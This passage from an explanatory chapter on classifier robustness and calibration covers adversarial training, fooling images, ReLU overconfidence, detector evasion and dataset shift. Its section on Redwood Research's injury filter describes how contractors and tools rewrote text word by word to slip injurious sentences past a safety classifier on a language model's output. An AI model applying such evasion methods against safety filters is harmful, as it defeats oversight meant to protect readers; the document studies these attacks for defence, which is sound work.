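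Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training, and it can lower accuracy on other kinds. When Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Ford and colleagues found the same problem with altered contrast. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training helps.

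### What it would take to close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures, the fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%.

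In a small study, people were also shown the pictures that AutoAttack had produced against the best network. They were estimated to get only about 90% right, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. So perhaps ten of the 26 points between the best classifier and a perfect score are due to flaws in the test. Training a network to match human accuracy would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network took. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the networks that were trained, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that larger versions of current methods won't be enough.

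The computation required already limits adversarial training on larger images. *Generalist++* (2025), which presents a framework combining ordinary and adversarial training, attributes the scarcity of adversarial training on large datasets to this requirement. Its ImageNet experiments used three attack steps instead of ten. For one standard network, the framework raised clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

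### Images that raise a robust classifier's score

The pictures that confused people in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues came from attacks on a robust network. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely confuse people, probably because they can succeed by changing only faint patterns. Once adversarial training has stopped a network from relying on those patterns, the attacker has to change visible ones.

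Ordinary and robust networks differ most clearly when the search has no tight limit on how much it can change the image. Such a search can end in high-scoring noise on an ordinary network, but raising a robust network's "dog" score tends to produce fur, ears and a muzzle. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which images optimised on robust networks also changed what people saw, or changed the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

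A robust network's score therefore follows visible evidence more closely. But even if a search for images that score highly as "dog" often produces a recognisable dog, other high-scoring images may not contain one. In the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied, confidently accepted images began to resemble the class as people see it for only a few classes. These were the classes whose regions of confidently accepted images had the fewest dimensions.

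Reznik and colleagues tested this with images on which two classifiers disagree. For each pair of four robust ImageNet classifiers, they chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier gave a high score to "lion" and the other to "race car". The generator kept the images fairly natural, so they all contained something that looked like an object. Sixty people each saw 168 of the 1,008 images and chose between the two labels.

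Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images built to target it. The average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each image always disagreed and people had to choose one of their two labels. The result therefore shows that none of the four did better than the others. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's own choice about 86% of the time, and Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier that saw the images as people do would have agreed with them about as often.

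On the one-third of images that produced the strongest disagreement, the classifiers gave the class they each favoured an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two competing classes. At least one classifier in each pair therefore gave a wrong class a probability near 1, even though people mostly agreed on what the object was.

Another 17 robust classifiers were not used in the search, so their results do not have this built-in average. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers showed no sign of agreeing with people more often. Much of the error was therefore specific to the classifiers under attack, but some was common to robust classifiers in general.

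### Redwood's injury classifier

Text has no equivalent of a small change to every pixel, so adversarial training on text needs another way to find attacks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used people to find them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a language model that is given three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury, and the filter discards the sentence if this score is too high. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The dangerous error is a low score for an injurious sentence, so the attackers tried to push scores down.

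Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. They then ran three rounds of attacks, and people labelled the results of each round.

1. Contractors wrote snippets that they considered injurious but that scored below 5%. This added 1,492 training snippets.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these snippets, and a program kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514.
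3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

In one recorded session with the tool, an attacker took a passage about searching among a hundred bodies and lowered its score from 67% to 0.2% in 23 minutes by changing a few words at a time.

Ziegler and colleagues asked readers to compare pairs of continuations, then chose the lowest threshold at which filtering did not noticeably reduce quality. The threshold was about 0.2%, so the filter discarded any sentence that the classifier rated as having at least a 1 in 500 chance of injury. They tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets from ordinary stories, of which 2,447 were injurious, and measured how long contractors needed to find a new adversarial example.

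| | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 0.174% | 0.18% |
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets flagged | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 | 44 |

The classifier trained on the first round alone missed three snippets, and the one trained on the first two rounds missed two. These counts are too small to rank the classifiers, but they show that the low miss rate came mainly from the strict threshold, since the classifier that had never trained on an attack did equally well. Such a strict threshold was practical because the language model could write another sentence whenever the filter rejected a harmless one, whereas a hospital that wrongly flagged a quarter of its healthy patients would have no such remedy.

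The attack times did double, but most of the contractors' successful examples were borderline, such as a text message that only hinted at a miscarriage. During the project, one researcher spent about an hour with the tool and got a much clearer case past the classifier, in which a character's "heart exploded, and he died instantly".

### The retraction and its explanations

The team later wrote that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. They had hoped for a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and they had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random stories or eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to write another explicit description of an injury that the classifier scored at 0.10%, well below the threshold.

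One of the researchers' explanations is that the classifier was too small to learn from the attacks. When they raised the threshold to 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most described injuries. But at the strict threshold of 0.2%, it flagged most rewrites of this kind. Training had apparently raised the rewrites' scores from below 0.2% to somewhat above it. That is enough to trigger the filter, but it does not suggest that the classifier recognised the injuries.

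A larger model would probably have recognised more of them. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on text classifiers of different sizes. The computing power needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a classifier ten times as large needed about four times as much. The computing power needed to build the model grows faster than that. However, Canale notes that in the original study of these data, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger model to make fewer mistakes but not to change their situation much.

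The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise signs of the attacks themselves. Contractors found simple tricks and reused them, and snippets rewritten word by word often read strangely. A classifier could learn to flag odd phrasing without getting better at recognising injuries. Contractors would then need more time for the same kind of attack, while the failure rate on ordinary stories would stay the same. Both happened, but the evidence is not conclusive because there were too few failures on ordinary stories to detect a modest improvement. Still, time per attack is a weak measure of robustness when the attackers use the same methods that produced the training data.

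Two further explanations concern how the team ran the attacks. First, the team told contractors to lower the score as far as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. This led them towards borderline cases, so the classifier saw few blatant injuries written to deceive it. Second, the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. Adversarial training on images generates new attacks against the updated weights in every batch, so an old trick soon stops working. Both problems look fixable, but the team did not test the fixes, and they did not consider the project either a success or proof that the method fails.

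The borderline cases also made the labels less reliable. Two people labelled every test snippet, and they disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary ones but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Some of the attacks had changed the snippet so much that its correct label was unclear, as with the CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer fitted their labels.

### Go programs that lose while predicting a win

Several of these difficulties don't arise in the board game Go. The rules determine the winner, a program can play as many training games as its developers can afford, and the best programs are stronger than any human. KataGo, one of the strongest, uses a neural network to score each position by its estimated probability of winning.

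Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing good Go. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo kept predicting a win until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

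*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three defences: training KataGo on hand-made positions of this kind, repeatedly attacking and retraining it, and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. Retraining had taught the programs to avoid particular versions of the trap without fixing the underlying weakness. Redwood's team suspected something similar of its own classifier, but a lack of skill at the task cannot explain the Go programs' failure.

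## Why scores can be near certain far from the training data

Adversarial training corrects a classifier on inputs close to real examples or to known attacks. But a classifier also scores inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. In one of the most common kinds of neural network, the score approaches near certainty as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction, even when no one is searching for a high score.

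### How a ReLU network extrapolates

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The points where units switch on or off divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant.

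Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, which moves it outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. In that last region, the logit of class k is

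z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the region's weights for class k and v_k · x is the weighted sum of the inputs. The gap between the logits of classes k and l is therefore

α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

The first term grows in proportion to α unless the two weighted sums are equal. As α increases, the class with the largest weighted sum leads the others by a growing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

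The theorem's only condition is that no region gives two classes identical weights. When it holds, then for almost every x, the highest class probability tends to 1 as α grows. The exceptions are inputs for which the two leading classes tie exactly. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for a normally trained network, and if a region breaks it, only the rays that end in that region are exempt.

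Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single measurement x, its training examples all lie between −3 and 3, and its logit for large x is 0.5x + 0.1. The score is 0.75 at x = 2 and 0.99996 at x = 20, far outside the training range. Temperature scaling only makes the score reach near certainty farther from the training data. Dividing the logit by 4 lowers the score at x = 20 to 0.93, but the score still reaches 0.99996 at about x = 81.

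Many newer networks use smooth units such as GELU, which is nearly zero on one side and nearly a straight line on the other. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the theorem does not automatically extend to these units, but the output of one GELU network still diverged in both directions. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that this keeps the logits bounded, so the score cannot tend to 1. The score can still come very close, since a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for 0.99995.

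### Networks whose scores return to even odds

A radial basis function network compares each input with the training examples x_i. Its logit for class k is

z_k(x) = Σ c_ki · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)

where the c_ki are learned coefficients and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every term vanishes, all the logits approach zero, and each of K classes gets a probability of 1/K.

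Hein and colleagues also prove how far an input must be from the training data for its scores to be nearly equal. With two classes, γ = 1 and coefficients that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both scores lie between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input at least 2.5 units from the nearest training example. Such a score reflects a lack of information about the input and is not a calibrated estimate, because a disease that affects one patient in a thousand does not become 50% likely when a scan looks strange. Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

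### Images that nobody recognises

The theorem applies once a ray has reached its last region. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so a ray may leave the set of possible images before it gets that far, and the evidence for images is therefore experimental.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used a program that mutated images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. One version mutated every pixel separately, while the other used a small network to draw the images, which favoured symmetry and repeated patterns. Both versions quickly produced images that looked nothing like digits but scored at least 99.99% on a classifier of handwritten digits.

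A classifier trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When pixels mutated separately, the median score was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the median for natural photographs. Following the gradient upward from a nearly uniform starting image produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that scored 99.99%.

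The patterned images often contained a real feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only has to learn what separates one class from another, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the region that real examples occupy. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Even when scores were averaged across three differently designed networks, the program still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 classes.

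Hein and colleagues tested whether limiting pixel values does much to prevent high scores far from the training data. They multiplied random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network gave some class a score of 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. After this, 99.9% of the images still scored above 95%.

### Training for low scores on noise

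The most direct fix is to train on unfamiliar inputs and penalise high scores on them. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, made by blurring shuffled photographs or random pixels. The loss on each noise image was the logarithm of its highest class probability, which is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability.

They also trained a worst-case version. For each noise image, they used projected gradient descent to search among images within 0.3 of it per pixel for the one with the highest score, then trained the network to lower that score. The table gives the average highest class probability for CIFAR-10 networks, where 0.10 would mean complete uncertainty.

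| Images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise its score | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered by an attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Training on plain noise worked for that noise but failed on inputs very close to it. The worst-case version worked on those inputs too, without making more mistakes on ordinary photographs. Neither version had any effect on CIFAR-100 photographs, which show other objects but have the same general structure as the training images. The worst-case version lowered the average score on attacked photographs, but the score still could not separate them from untouched ones (AUC 0.51).

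The networks remained ReLU networks, so the theorem still applied. After worst-case training, noise had to be multiplied by 45 instead of 8 to reach a score of 99.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the required factor did not change.

### A class for everything else

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real images from other collections. Another option is to add a class to the classifier for "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues tried this with their unrecognisable images. It failed on handwritten digits, where the program could still find images that scored 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median score from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the extra class. The same kind of program had drawn these pictures under human guidance. The network had apparently learned to recognise the program's drawing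 style, so this result is weak evidence about images made in other ways.

An ordinary extra class also has a linear logit in the outermost regions, so another class can still overtake it. Rashid and colleagues gave it a logit that grows faster. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the activations just before the output, the extra logit is

w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

with every weight w positive. As an invented example with one activation g, let an ordinary class have the logit g and the extra class 0.1g² − 3. At g = 2 the logits are 2 and −2.6, and the ordinary class wins easily. At g = 20 they are 20 and 37. Rashid and colleagues prove that with this change, and under the same condition as in the original theorem, the probability of "none of these" tends to 1 along almost every ray.

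They compared the method with several others on CIFAR-10, using 300,000 random images as outliers for the methods that need them. Each method had a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that also passed. The far-away inputs were noise images multiplied by 10,000. The six other collections included two kinds of noise within the valid pixel range.

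| Method | Far-away noise accepted | Six other collections, share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% |
| Extra class with squared activations | 0% | 6% |
| Density model | 0% | 38% |

The 20% is an average of five training runs, and its reported margin of error matches what would result if one run accepted everything and the other four accepted nothing. So an ordinary extra class may work or fail completely far from the data, depending on chance in training. The squared logit removes that risk, but on the six collections it did no better than the ordinary extra class. The guarantee applies only in the limit far from the data. Closer to the data, performance depends on how well the outliers used in training represent what the classifier will encounter, and on CIFAR-100 the new method still accepted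 26% of unfamiliar images.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

Outlier training needs examples of the unfamiliar. A Bayesian last layer instead takes account of how uncertain the network's final weights are. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single set of final weights with a normal distribution around it and average the score over that distribution. For two classes, the averaged score is approximately σ(z′), with

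z′ = z / √(1 + (π/8) · v)

where z is the usual logit and v is its variance under the uncertain weights. Far out, z and √v both grow in proportion to distance, so z′ levels off.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the weight of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5. The score at x = 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.72. At x = 20 it falls from 0.99996 to 0.83, and it stays at about 0.83 for larger x. The limit depends on how uncertain the weights are, and it need not be close to even odds.

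The method needs no retraining, and in this approximation it leaves every two-class decision unchanged. For a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, it reduced the average score on far-away noise from 99% to 51%, but it also reduced the average score on ordinary test images from 96% to 76%. The proof covers only two classes. With ten classes, the average score on far-away noise fell to 17% for CIFAR-10 but remained at 99.9% for handwritten digits. A version that treated the weights of all layers as uncertain reduced the score for digits to 56%, but it needed more computation.

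Unlike pixel values, some medical inputs have no fixed range. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the date of a scan. One network learned to predict the stage of the disease from brain scans made between 2005 and 2008. Its ECE was 0.10 on test scans from that period and 0.52 on scans made between 2016 and 2022. A Bayesian last layer reduced the ECE on the later scans to 0.38, but the predictions for those scans were nearly useless, and limiting the scores could not fix that. A network that also used each patient's earlier scans and diagnoses predicted better, and its ECE with the same Bayesian layer was 0.18. The later test set contained only 42 people.

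### Detectors under attack

A separate detector checks whether an input is similar enough to the training data for the classifier's score to be trusted, without changing the score itself. The simplest detector uses the highest class probability. Others use the raw logits, the distance to the nearest decision boundary, or, like the density model in the table, how common the network's internal activations were in training. Rejection is a good reason to distrust a high score, but acceptance is much weaker evidence that the score is reliable when someone may have optimised the input against the detector too.

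Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, altered unfamiliar images so that CIFAR-10 detectors would treat them as familiar. For the detector that uses the highest class probability, the AUC was 0.58 when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, 0.25 at 4/255 and 0.04 at 8/255. At 8/255, the altered images nearly always scored as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 photographs. An attacker could evade a rule that distrusts the very highest scores by stopping at an ordinary score.

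Stoica and colleagues propose a repair that adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median of their familiarity scores. Images with a high median get a bonus if the 25 scores agree closely. Against attacks of size 8/255, this raised the best detector's AUC from 0.18 to 0.59, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, 82% of the attacked images still passed. On CIFAR-100, no version's AUC exceeded 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Adding more noise improves detection under attack but makes it worse on unattacked images. For one detector, quadrupling the noise raised the AUC under attack from 0.19 to 0.54 and lowered it on unattacked images from 0.91 to 0.85.

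Most of these attacks targeted the original familiarity score, not the repaired one. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the full detector, at 4/255 and with five noisy copies, and found that it did less damage than the standard attack. They take this as evidence of robustness, but their adaptive attack may have been weak, because a good one should do at least as much damage as an attack that ignores the defence.

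According to *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), earlier detectors treat attacked images of known classes as unfamiliar, which leads to many false alarms. One response is to train the detector on attacked images from both familiar and unfamiliar classes.

The highest class probability is again misleading when the aim is to catch any attacked image. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), its AUC for telling clean images from attacked ones was 0.02 at 8/255, because the attack had made the wrong class so probable. A detector that measured how stable the classifier's decision was under small changes reached 0.73. The one adaptive attack in the experiment, which also aimed for stability, evaded this detector but fooled the classifier less often, so the detector still made the attack harder.

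## What a change of data does to calibration

Inputs far from the training data are an extreme case. More often, a classifier is used at a hospital with different patients or a different scanner, and the inputs still look ordinary. Its scores can then be badly wrong with no sign of trouble. The kind of shift determines whether they can be corrected without new labels.

### When only the prevalence changes

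Under label shift, the property becomes more or less common, but true cases and non-cases each look the same as before. Suppose the share of true cases, the prevalence, changes from π to π′. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score s is a true case are

π / (1 − π) × P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)

The second factor stays the same, because the score depends only on the input. If the scores were calibrated at the old prevalence, these odds were s / (1 − s). Dividing by the old prior odds and multiplying by the new ones gives the corrected score s′:

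s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

If a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then used for screening where 1% are sick, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about an 8% chance of disease. The score originally meant odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people screened, 100 are sick. If 9% of the sick and 1% of the healthy score about 0.9, that group contains 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones. A 90% chance of disease in this population requires an original score of 0.9989.

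The correction adds the same constant, here −4.6, to every logit, so the ranking doesn't change. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it never moves a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Platt scaling can make it by adjusting its constant b, but it needs labelled examples from the new population.

Label shift is unusual in that unlabelled data are enough to estimate the new prevalence. Let F be the share of new inputs that score above some threshold, TPR the share of true cases that do so, and FPR the false positive rate. Then F = π′ · TPR + (1 − π′) · FPR, and so

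π′ = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lipton and colleagues extend this idea to many classes. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the FPR when true cases are rare. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and a prevalence of 1%, the classifier flags 10.8% of inputs. If the new scanner has raised the FPR to 10.5% without anyone noticing, the formula gives a prevalence of 1.6%, and the corrected probability for a score of 0.9 is 13% instead of 8%.

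### When the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, each input keeps its chance of having the property, and only the mix of inputs changes. Classifiers often give the same score to inputs with different chances. What matters for calibration is the average chance among the inputs that share a score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = E[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ]

The classifier that scored every scan 0.5 was calibrated overall when half the scans were frontal, because 20% of frontal and 80% of lateral scans showed the disease. If the share of frontal scans rises to 90%, the overall disease rate falls from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the score is now too high on average. It was already too high for frontal scans before the shift, but it was too low for lateral scans by the same amount, so the two errors cancelled out in the average.

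Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the relation between scores and frequencies stays the same under covariate shift if and only if this average stays the same at every score:

E_old[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ] = E_new[ P(Y = 1 | X) | S = s ]

They call this the expectation consistency condition. When it holds, the shift leaves calibration unchanged, whether it was good or bad. In their example, the input is a single number x, the score is 1 − x²/4 and the true chance is 1 − |x|/2. The old inputs centre on −0.5 and the new ones on 0.5. Both x = −1 and x = 1 get a score of 0.75 and have a true chance of 0.5, so that score is too high by 0.25 both before and after the shift, even though x = 1 has become the more common of the two.

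A hospital that expects to receive more scans of one kind can use its existing labelled data to check whether the classifier will stay calibrated. It can compare how often the disease is present in each kind of scan at the same score. If the rates are equal, a change in the mix will not harm calibration. This check only works for kinds of scan that are already in the labelled data.

The usual correction is importance weighting, in which an engineer gives each old labelled example the weight p_new(x) / p_old(x) and then recalibrates. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratio. In the scan example, frontal scans get a weight of 1.8 and lateral ones 0.2, which gives the correct disease rate of 0.26. The method becomes unstable when the weights are large. If 10 of 10,000 calibration scans are lateral and half of the new ones are, those 10 scans account for half of the total weight. If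 the new scanner produces images unlike any in the old data, no finite weight can correct for the difference.

Dong and colleagues instead train the classifier so that the two averages match. This requires an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X), which they get from a second output layer trained on the old labels. The method avoids extreme weights, but the estimate is likely to be worst for kinds of input that the old data lacked.

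### When the label means something else

Under concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, but the chance of the property given the input changes. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this. A monitoring program without labels has only the inputs and the scores computed from them. If the distribution of inputs is unchanged, so is the distribution of anything the program calculates from them, and it will raise an alarm no more often than before. For example, if an editor decides that bruises now count as injuries, the same kinds of story will arrive and get the same scores, even though the correct labels for some of them have changed.

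A few labels can reveal a large change. Suppose 10% of stories with scores near 0.1 contained an injury under the old rule, and 30% do under the new one. Among 50 freshly labelled stories with scores in that range, the editor would expect 5 with an injury under the old rule but find about 15, which is nearly five standard deviations more.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change, and unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed without showing which correction the scores need. If twice as many scans as usual score above 0.9, the disease may have spread, and the scores should then go up. But a new scanner with higher contrast could cause the same increase even if the disease is no more common, and raising the scores would then add to the error.

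The meaning of a label can also be unclear from the start because people disagree. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to majority votes and another to the share of people who chose each answer. The second temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 times the first for photographs and about 2.2 to 3.5 times the first for pairs of sentences, where people judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A classifier calibrated to majority votes can therefore be nearly certain about a pair that many readers judge differently. The ratio may be higher for sentence pairs partly because that dataset collects unusually ambiguous ones.

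### Damaged images and the case for ensembles

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They trained and calibrated every classifier on undamaged data, then tested it on images damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, or on corrupted data from online advertising. The table shows the median ECE over the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. Dropout here means averaging many predictions from one network, with random parts switched off each time.

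| Data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.109 |
| Advertising, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
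| Advertising, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.116 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on the images, but much less as the damage grew, and it made calibration worse on the advertising data. A single temperature fitted to clean data corrects for the network's overconfidence on that data, and it stays the same when damage lowers the accuracy.

Averaging an ensemble's scores can somewhat reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, because separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on strange ones. If three networks score a blurred image 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is 0.68. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so the improvement doesn't come from size alone. As with ensembles of reward models, averaging doesn't correct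 mistakes that all the members share.

None of the methods made high scores reliable. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes to the test data. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences it scored at 0.9 or more.

### Eight tasks with realistic shifts

Blurring photographs is a convenient way to test calibration, but it poorly imitates the change in images when a classifier is used at a new hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used shifts that occur in practice.

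| Task | Classes | What differs in the new data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living things (Living17) | 17 | Other subgroups of each class |
| Objects and animals (Entity30) | 30 | Other subgroups of each class |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, disease rate |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Camera, country, disease rate |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
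| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Place and mix of species |
| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Drawings and paintings instead of photographs |

For each task, the study trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge, general image collections. It repeated this with five training losses, for 420 models in all, and compared ten ways of calibrating them afterwards.

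Fine-tuned foundation models were clearly better calibrated on the shifted data than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration method was used afterwards. Comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining showed that the advantage came from pretraining, not model size. Recalibration still helped the fine-tuned models.

For single models, the most reliable fix was to add pictures of textures to the calibration set before fitting a temperature as usual. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one texture for every ten ordinary images and labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift even for mammograms, which look nothing like textures. It did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, and once every method had access to the textures, the differences between methods were no longer statistically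 significant.

A single temperature applies equally to shifted and unshifted images, so the textures must work by lowering the classifier's scores on both. In an invented example, a two-class network scores its answers 0.95 and is right 95% of the time on the original data, but only 80% of the time at a new hospital. If the textures raise the temperature from 1 to 2, the 0.95 becomes 0.81. The gap between score and accuracy then shrinks from 0.15 to 0.01 at the new hospital, but grows from zero to 0.14 on the original data.

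Roschewitz and colleagues saw such a trade-off in five of the eight tasks, most clearly with the textures. A developer who expects only mild shifts may therefore do better without the textures. In the fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with textures still gave the best average calibration over original and shifted data in six of the eight tasks.

Changing the training loss can have a similar effect. Label smoothing replaces the label 1 with a slightly lower target, such as 0.975 for two classes, and entropy regularisation penalises very uneven class probabilities. Before recalibration, networks trained from scratch with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was 50% lower than after standard training. After recalibration, however, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

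Averaging three models improved calibration on both original and shifted data. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift, but in five tasks calibrating the average worked better on the original data. This fits a known effect of averaging, which makes a classifier more accurate without making it more confident. An average of calibrated models therefore tends to be underconfident on familiar data, and that underconfidence is useful under shift. Adding textures as well often made ensembles worse, probably because the combination lowered confidence too much. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each calibrated with ordinary temperature scaling.

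Foundation models can still be poorly calibrated when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that one model for satellite images had an ECE of 0.400 under artificial cloud. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images left the ECE at 0.403, and an ensemble removed only part of the error. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) found that calibration and accuracy under shift were largely independent across more than 500 models, so good accuracy on shifted data does not guarantee good calibration.

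### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, released a score for predicting sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

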